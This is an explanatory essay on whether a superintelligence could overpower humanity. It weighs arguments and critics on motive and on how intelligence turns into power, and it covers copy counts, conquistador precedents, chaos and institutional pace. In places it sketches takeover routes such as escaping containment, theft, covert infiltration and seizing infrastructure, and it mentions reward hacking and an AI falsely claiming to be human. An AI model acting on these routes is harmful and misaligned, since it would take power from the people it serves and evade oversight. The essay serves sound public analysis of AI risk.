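# Could a superintelligence overpower humanity? The arguments, and how to explain them to people who doubt them

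## What is claimed and what is in dispute

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans, and than human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work, from physics and programming to strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built one yet. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have worried since the 1960s about what such a machine could do to the people who made it. The worry reached a wider public in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The subject has since become a political dispute, and a confusing one, because a person who says that AI will not destroy humanity may be denying any of several different claims.

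The central claim in dispute is that a superintelligence could win if it acted against humanity. This is a claim about capability, so someone can accept it without expecting a superintelligence to try, just as they can accept that the United States could conquer Luxembourg without expecting an invasion. A system acts against humanity, as the term is used here, when it takes what people need to live or to govern themselves. It need not hate people to do this; people drain marshes without hating the animals that live there.

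Three further questions are separate: whether anyone will build a superintelligence, whether it would want anything that harms people, and whether its makers could make it safe. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini divide the wider case in a similar way in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of the philosophical arguments. They ask why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that might end in catastrophe, and why people would deploy such systems anyway. The conditional covers only getting power and what follows from it. Accepting it therefore doesn't require believing that superintelligence is near, and someone who expects superintelligence next year can still doubt that thinking alone could beat eight billion people with armies.

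Safety depends mostly on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. Bales and colleagues explain why this is hard with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries a task, receives a numerical reward and changes so as to earn more of it. The designers of one system rewarded it for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Sceptics reply that people design these machines and that a catastrophe would be bad for business, so companies have a financial reason to make them safe. This is partly reasonable, but good intentions help little if the bad behaviour appears only after deployment. Even a complete solution to alignment would not settle whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity if it tried, because it would prevent the attack without ensuring that an attack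 would fail.

### The terms

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the extinction argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Under that definition, the claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity is very nearly true by definition, since a system that surpasses humans at war will presumably beat them at war. The definition at the start of this section covers only cognitive work, so it leaves open whether better thinking turns into greater force. It also doesn't require consciousness or humanlike feelings. Bales and colleagues suggest that "supercapability" would be a more apt word, because what matters is skill at tasks that are useful for gaining power.

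"More capable" is also ambiguous. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is qualitatively better. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Some arguments about AI power require only speed, and these are stronger because a fast mind of a familiar kind is much easier to reason about than an unfamiliar kind of mind.

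A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder to prevail over everyone else combined. Being the strongest single party is not enough, because the others can form an alliance. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. Extinction is the death of everyone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and OpenAI Foundation board member, combines the first two ideas in his definition of AI takeover, which Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026). In a takeover as Christiano defines it, AI systems with their own goals make the decisions on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

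A decisive threat is one that could end in extinction or disempowerment. Speed does not matter, so a loss of control that took thirty years would count if nobody could reverse it. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors in charge would not count. Nor would a dictatorship that used obedient AI to hold down its subjects, because some humans would still be in control. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, considers that the more serious danger. The definition includes disempowerment without death, which some readers may feel is a lesser matter that inflates the threat. Christiano answers that a takeover would end human sovereignty and self-determination even if nobody died, and Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility.

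### Why a machine might act against people

The usual account of why a superintelligence might be motivated to overpower humanity has two parts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If intelligence is skill at finding means, an observer cannot infer a system's ends from how intelligent it is. The instrumental convergence thesis, from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, holds that certain subgoals, such as gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and improving oneself, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. In an example from Bales and colleagues, a system that wanted only to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers. Competition for resources can also create conflict between parties whose aims look compatible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments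 to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Everything could be a red cube, but the two are still in conflict if there is too little energy for both projects.

Both parts have critics. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept orthogonality for skill at finding means, but argue that a machine would need a richer intelligence to threaten humanity, one that includes reflection on its own goals, and that such reflection would lead it away from monstrous ones. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. The main doubt about instrumental convergence, which I think is too easy to overlook, is that a subgoal that serves most possible goals may not serve the particular goals that training will produce. Grace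 adds that the drive to control everything belongs to an ideal maximiser, an agent that always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of value, and that no physical system quite fits that description. She describes a world in which AI systems run shops and direct traffic competently and never try to control more, because their makers did not build them to behave that way. If she is right, the attack may never come, though this would not change the claim about how an attack would end if it did.

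### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The idea originated with the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was hopeful, and wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). But he said it would be the last invention people need make provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

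Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage at a NASA symposium in 1993 and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge offered an analogy but little explanation of how a superintelligence could overpower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, tried to supply one in his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He warned readers against picturing an AI as a strange kind of person, and sketched a route from intelligence to physical power through molecular nanotechnology. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the problem at length for philosophers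 and policymakers and gave the debate much of its vocabulary, including the term "decisive strategic advantage". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public, which tells a takeover scenario as a story. Its title goes well beyond the conditional claim, because it also takes a position on motive and on safety. *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares also worked on, does the same. In it, Bensinger and colleagues write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

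### Opinion in late 2026

The dispute intensified in September 2026. Franzen recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

Two months later Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells reports that he put the risk at roughly a coin flip if development goes on as fast as possible, and that he saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. In an interview the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel,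 2026), he gave more exact figures. He put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1, and the chance of superintelligence within the year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI board. For comparison, Bales and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that an AI catastrophe was more than 10 per cent likely by 2070.

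Such numbers combine the chances that someone builds a superintelligence, that its goals are bad, that control fails and that it then wins. They don't estimate the chance that it would win given the other three. Christiano was blunter about whether it would win. He told Patel that if systems were much better than people at almost everything, humans would have "very little chance of competing with them or controlling them".

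At the lectures, Hinton spoke about control. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports him saying that being intelligent is very different from wanting what humans want, and that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared human oversight of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. The comparison makes it easy to believe that control would fail, but it assumes a lot about the contest that would follow, because the adult already has a body and can move freely around the house.

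The sceptics are also eminent, and they dispute different claims. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether it is possible, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. By Jordan's account, Hinton believes that science has worked out how the brain learns, can copy it in silicon and can pool what all the copies learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

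The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a more detailed argument in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He grants that AI systems already improve parts of the machinery by which they learn, but denies that this amounts to a self-sustaining process. He compares it to seventy years of attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals, in which chemists have produced many of the components but never a working cell. The comparison counts against an intelligence explosion that needs no human help, but counts less against superintelligence itself, which might arrive with human researchers involved at every stage. According to Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, Christiano drew the opposite lesson in his second lecture from the same autumn's surge of AI results in mathematics. He granted that machine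 learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but said it is similar enough that the same surge could happen there.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems were "totally preventable" and came from badly designed containment. That argument is about safety, but a remark he made in Seoul in October, reported in Korean by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, comes closer to the conditional claim. He said that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no system with sudden superpowers can appear and dominate humanity. If he is right about the pace, no single system may ever get far enough ahead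 of the rest to do so. But Grace's outline of the standard case allows for a slow version, in which AI systems accumulate power and resources over time because they are better at getting them. Gradual progress protects against that only if people keep the means to stop it.

### The steps from intelligence to victory

Most public scepticism is about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or whether its makers can contain it. The conditional claim also has weak points. Its most demanding version, in which the system wins and then carries on without people, depends on six steps, and an objection to one may not affect the others.

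1. Superior thinking brings superior practical ability. The objection is that much of what stands between an idea and its result is not a thinking problem at all: experiments take time, and institutions change slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, for instance, argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects.

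2. A system that exists only as software can act in the physical world, through persuasion, money, intrusion into computers or machines that people have connected to it. Here the objection is that people can confine it or switch it off. Vinge thought confinement hopeless. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly; at that ratio a single day for the jailers gives the prisoner some 2,700 years to come up with "helpful advice" that leads to release.

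3. The system can reach self-sufficiency, the point at which AI systems could keep their power, chips and machines running without human labour. Until then, killing its workers would also be suicide. Chip production and electricity grids depend on long supply chains full of people, and a sceptic can reasonably ask how a machine would replace them all.

4. Automated industry can grow quickly enough to outproduce everyone else. Whether it can depends on its doubling time, the time a stock of machines takes to become twice as large, and so on energy, materials and how much of itself the industry can make.

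5. The lead becomes decisive before anyone can catch up or strike back. LeCun's point about gradual progress belongs here, as does the hope that other AI systems, loyal to people, would hold the balance.

6. Nobody can undo the result. Conquered peoples have often regained their freedom, though their conquerors usually needed them alive and working.

AI systems could overpower humanity without everything on this list. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a very large number of capable systems, if they cooperated, might gain as much power as one brilliant system. They also note that people may willingly hand power to AI systems because they are useful, as when a military gives an AI control of its drones. That AI would not have to find a way to act in the physical world, because its owners would have given it one.

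## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

A machine could out-think people in four ways: it could think faster, run as many copies of itself, have those copies work together more closely than people do, and reason better. People tend to group these advantages together when arguing about AI and power, but the advantages help with different kinds of work, and a sceptic may accept some and reject others.

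Speed is the easiest advantage to picture. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person and get through a year of thought in under an hour. The page rightly offers this as an illustration rather than a prediction, since nobody knows how many transistor operations it takes to match a neuron. Speed helps most when each thought depends on the one before, because adding workers does little to speed up such work. It also helps in any contest won by whoever reacts first. It helps very little while the system waits for a chemical reaction to finish.

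Copies help with work that can be divided. A company that wants another first-rate engineer has to find someone with twenty years of schooling and practice, but if the engineer were software, the company could copy a file. However, running more copies and running them faster use the same computers. A data centre that can run a thousand copies at human speed might instead run one copy a thousand times faster, if its chips allowed that, but it cannot do both.

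Coordination should be easier among copies than among strangers, because copies start with the same skills and vocabulary and can immediately understand one another's notes. Dividing the work would still be hard. A manager with a million new employees would have to find something for each of them to do, and a million researchers do not solve one problem a million times faster than one. Copies also share blind spots, so a mistake that fools one will probably fool the rest. Whether they would coordinate against people is a separate question about motive.

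Quality of reasoning is the hardest of the four to measure. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects on his blog The Technium that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Scott Alexander and his colleagues answer this kind of objection in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by citing a mostly joking 2017 paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size also has many dimensions, and it is unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because a superintelligence as defined here beats people at nearly all cognitive work, taken task by task, and comparing them this way doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

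### Counting the copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to estimate how many copies of AI systems there might be. The systems in his example can do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer, but no better, because he deliberately set superintelligence aside.

His estimate depends on the fact that developing such a system takes far more computing than running it, much as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than any customer spends on using it. Whoever owns the computers that trained the first system can therefore run a great many copies of it:

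copies running for one year = training compute ÷ (compute one copy uses per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky based his inputs on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power a human-level system would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough to run about 317 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He chose inputs that fit a system arriving around 2036, and says the report's central estimates would give a higher number.

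Developers now seldom publish either figure, so a calculation for late 2026 has to rely on round assumptions. Suppose a large training run takes 10²⁷ FLOP. A language model does roughly two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number used in the calculation) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. A model with 500 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second therefore uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is also Karnofsky's figure.

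| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | One copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's system of about 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 317 million |
| Round figures for 2026 | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | about 317,000 |
| The same, with a model ten times cheaper to run | 10²⁷ | 10¹³ | about 3.2 million |

So with present-day inputs, the formula gives a workforce the size of a large city's, far smaller than the human population. Chips are also less efficient at generating text than at training, which could make the real figures several times smaller. But the formula counts the computing power only once, although the computers can be used again. A 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs hardware that does about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The same hardware could run 1.2 million copies, at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, for as long as it had electricity. Each copy would also work about 8,760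 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee.

How much one copy could do is much less certain than how many copies there could be. In Karnofsky's example, each has the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, so the copies can earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies with the computers they have. From there, he thinks, the population could reach billions. He uses this estimate to argue that AIs weaker than a superintelligence would be enough to overpower humanity. If a population of that size, with ordinary human skills, set out to disempower humanity, it would be "a civilization-level problem". This seems right if the skills are general. But a million copies of a system that writes excellent code and cannot tell which projects are worth doing would be a far less formidable workforce than one would expect from their number.

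### What the results of 2026 show

Until recently, the only examples of superhuman thinking came from games such as chess and Go, but AI-written mathematical proofs are now better ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (*The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026), counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed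 open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

Able people had worked on many of these problems for decades, so the results are hard to describe as just a large amount of ordinary human work. djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Raw speed would help most in finding counterexamples, so their smaller share suggests that the AIs reasoned better, as well as more. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed.

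AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings and people supervised the work, so the 26 per cent figure is uncertain, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

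None of this happened in a wet lab. A computer can check a proof line by line, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, so the system can easily find out whether each attempt worked. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI does on tasks of that kind and what it does on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The physical sciences are harder still, because someone has to do the experiment. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, as new ideas outpaced tests, and about 25 per cent said that it had shrunk.

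### Apes and conquistadors

The most common argument that intelligence brings power is that humans dominate other animals. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people decide to do with forests.

A good objection to this analogy is that for most of their existence, humans were not much more powerful than other large animals. The technologies that made them far more powerful accumulated over the last few thousand years, with no comparable change in the human brain, so the objection attributes human power to culture. But chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated very little, so some difference in mental ability must have made the accumulation possible. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to repeat that slow accumulation, since it would start with most of what humans have written down. The analogy still can't show how much extra power a given amount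 of extra intelligence brings, because it is a single case in which the more intelligent species also had hands.

Small groups of humans have sometimes overpowered much larger groups of humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, collected three examples in a post for the research group AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, marched back to the coast, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and absorbed its survivors into his army. He stormed the capital two years after landing. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, captured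 ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, sometimes from opponents who had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place and only somewhat better technology. He doubts that equipment explains this, because he doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He thinks the difference was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests, such as the conquest of the Canary Islands.

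Disease is the obvious rival explanation. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed their emperor and his heir, and so helped to start the civil war that Pizarro found on arrival. Kokotajlo answers that in Mexico the epidemic came only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, and that it killed Cortés's local allies as well. An empire that had lost nine-tenths of its people would still vastly outnumber Pizarro's 168 soldiers, but it would probably also have lost its chain of command, its harvest and its will to fight, so its strength may have fallen by much more than nine-tenths. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, which makes his the cleanest of the three cases. It is also the least like a takeover of the world, because he wanted ports and left the inland empires in place.

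The Spanish also had many local allies. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, many of them from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish, roughly 1 per cent of their own side, led this coalition to victory and then betrayed it, breaking their treaties and ruling their former allies too. Kokotajlo thinks this makes the example more relevant to AI. He suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers, that ends with the advisers somehow in charge.

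The cases are good evidence against the common assumption that a party must start with most of the world's resources to end up with them. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because nobody supposes that the Spanish were cleverer than the Aztecs. Their advantage was experience, and no AI system will have had practice at taking over the world. Kokotajlo supposes that greater intelligence would give an AI the kind of advantage that experience gave Cortés, which is plausible but does not follow from what happened in Mexico. He says that he is not a historian. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion had not changed.

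### Things that no mind can predict

Some limits on intelligence come from physics. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), question the common assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people in virtually every domain. Their main reason is chaos, the tendency of some systems to amplify tiny differences until prediction fails. A companion piece, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), uses pinball as an example.

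Picture three round disks in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with a ball bouncing between them. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between disks is 5 centimetres. Suppose that someone knows the ball's sideways position only to within a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, two paths that distance apart strike it at points whose surfaces face slightly different ways, by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference to 2d/R. By the time the two paths have crossed the gap they are at least 2Ld/R apart, and with these measurements 2L/R is 5. So the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce:

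uncertainty after N bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × starting uncertainty

If the starting uncertainty is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk. The forecaster no longer knows whether the ball will hit the next disk. More thinking doesn't help, and better instruments hardly help. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out measuring the ball's position much more finely than the width of an atom anyway.

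Heninger infers that someone who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy that performs consistently well in it. The mathematics is sound but the inference is doubtful, and he supplies much of the counterevidence himself. Expert pinball players do very well by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. Readers who discussed *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, strongly disputed the inference. Control needs much less foresight than prediction does, because a controller can keep observing and correcting. The plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape in milliseconds if left alone, but fast control systems that are not especially sophisticated hold it in place. A player who really needed a high score might also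 alter the table itself, for example by putting a magnet under it.

A reply in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* likewise argues that a good planner would choose a plan that does not depend on predicting unpredictable things. Chaos does rule out some of what fiction attributes to superintelligence, such as a scheme that depends on crowds, markets and weather for years and unfolds exactly as predicted. But it gives humanity no particular protection, because human generals face the same limits on prediction and are slower to correct their mistakes.

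The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections and wars, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project answers that there is no reason to expect the best humans to be at the limit of what is possible. It argues that experts in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later found ordinary people who forecast better. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, that this misses their point. They count what people can do with tools, including AI, as human ability, so it rises as the tools improve. They add that vast amounts of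 calculation don't give a decisive advantage in forecasting, as they do in chess. They may well be right about elections, but forecasting is a small part of what wins a conflict, and their point about tools assumes that people still have AI tools that work for them.

### Experiments and tools

A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person still has to wait for cells to divide. Suppose a project takes ten years, eight spent on thinking and two on experiments that nobody can speed up. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take two years, so it would be five times faster. If the experiments took eight of the ten years instead, instant thinking would shorten the project only to eight years.

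Narayanan and Kapoor make a social version of this argument in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes. They write that the most valuable new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy, and that societies will not allow such experiments to multiply quickly. They contrast the game-playing program AlphaZero, which trained against itself in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could use each round of driving to improve the next. Alexander and his colleagues reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They argue that the cars took so long because present AI needs far more examples than people do, and that this inefficiency need not be permanent.

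The reply works better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A better reasoner can choose more informative experiments, run many at once and learn more from each, which would shorten those eight years considerably but not eliminate them. More importantly for this question, many of the delays come from care for the people involved. A participant in the pinball discussion notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days and may then take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. Much of that time goes to protecting patients. A system acting against humanity would have no reason to take those precautions, but it would still need its product to work, and finding out whether it did would take time and equipment.

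The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that human power belongs to a vast accumulated collection of tools, in which human brains are one component. In a critique published alongside *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, he argues that if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Engines and power plants already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double that efficiency only a couple of times. He also accuses writers on superintelligence of using "intelligence" to mean sometimes cognitive ability and sometimes the ability to achieve goals in general.

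The accusation is often fair, and it applies to MIRI's definition of superintelligence, which includes military capacities. Vinding also supports his view with evidence that the amount of computation has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has been fairly stable, even declining slightly. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who calls Intel a self-improving superintelligence because its faster chips run the software that designs its next chips. Naam observes that Intel's growth slowed as it got larger.

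Intel, however, needed people at every stage. When computers do some steps of a process and people do the rest, speeding up the computers helps only until the human steps hold everything up. We would therefore expect cheap computing to bring only modest growth, as it has for decades, and that record is weaker evidence about a system that could do all of the cognitive steps. Such a system would still be limited by hardware and energy, the bottlenecks Vinding names, and how quickly those could grow depends on industry. In a conflict, though, it wouldn't need to improve on existing tools. If one side in a war has taken control of the other's engines, the efficiency of those engines matters little to who wins. Vinding finds it extremely difficult to imagine any agent gaining that control, because so many people run the infrastructure together. This is his best point, and cleverness alone doesn't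 answer it, since the system would need a specific way to take control of the machines or the people who run them.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, is the best-known statement of the view that the world will absorb AI slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects spread over decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adoption, when people and firms change how they work. Each stage can only go so fast, and the effects come with adoption. They write that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence, and that people have always gained power through technology.

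They argue in their guide that faster progress in the laboratory therefore does not translate directly into faster change outside it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay does. In medicine, Kapoor and colleagues note, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They want that reform, and they don't treat the bottlenecks as permanent.

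The AI Futures Project's main reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, although the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised software for predicting sepsis, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. The adopters who matter most in a takeover would be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are already willing adopters, as Anthropic's figures for 2026 confirm. The US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers by the summer of 2025. Olivia Helens adds in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies.

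These replies are persuasive about speed, but they don't address the deeper disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe what happens when people decide whether to use a tool. A hospital can decline to buy software, and a regulator can withhold a licence. This power to refuse is a real obstacle to a system that needs permission, as it would in most scenarios where people hand over control gradually. It is much less of an obstacle to theft, fraud or sabotage, which don't depend on adoption. A bank that takes ten years to replace its old computers also gives intruders ten more years to break into them.

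## How a system without a body could act in the world

An AI without a body can still get physical work done if it has money, authority, the ability to persuade people, or control of machines. The head of a mining company may open pits on three continents just by reading, talking and signing things, while other people and machines do the digging. This example helps answer many people's first objection, which is that an AI is only a program on a computer and so cannot dig a trench or hold a rifle.

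Human criminals who work only through computers show the minimum that is possible without physical presence. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Other North Koreans took remote jobs at American companies under false names. Christina Chapman, whom a US court sentenced in 2025, kept their work laptops running in her Arizona home, in a scheme that reached more than 300 companies and earned about $17 million. All of the North Koreans' work was cognitive, so a superintelligence would by definition be better at nearly all of it. But they also had a state that fed them and protected them from arrest, while an AI would be running on computers that belong to somebody else.

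### Earning and spending money

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Its instructions (quoted in Willison, *Project Vend*) were to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers, and they warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers, while people from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, that Claudius claimed for a while to be a human in a blue blazer, and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

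A second phase used newer models, gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers, and added machines in New York and London. Claudius then rarely had a losing week, although The Decoder notes that people could still manipulate it and it still made legal errors. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a similar machine in their newsroom in late 2025, talked the AI into giving stock away, and the machine lost hundreds of dollars.

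These trials are a year old, and today's models would probably do better, but they are still far from what a takeover would need. A modern chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars, and auditors, tax inspectors and human directors would scrutinize any business that could pay for one. Theft is faster, as the Bybit case shows, but stolen money is hard to spend on anything as conspicuous as a chip factory.

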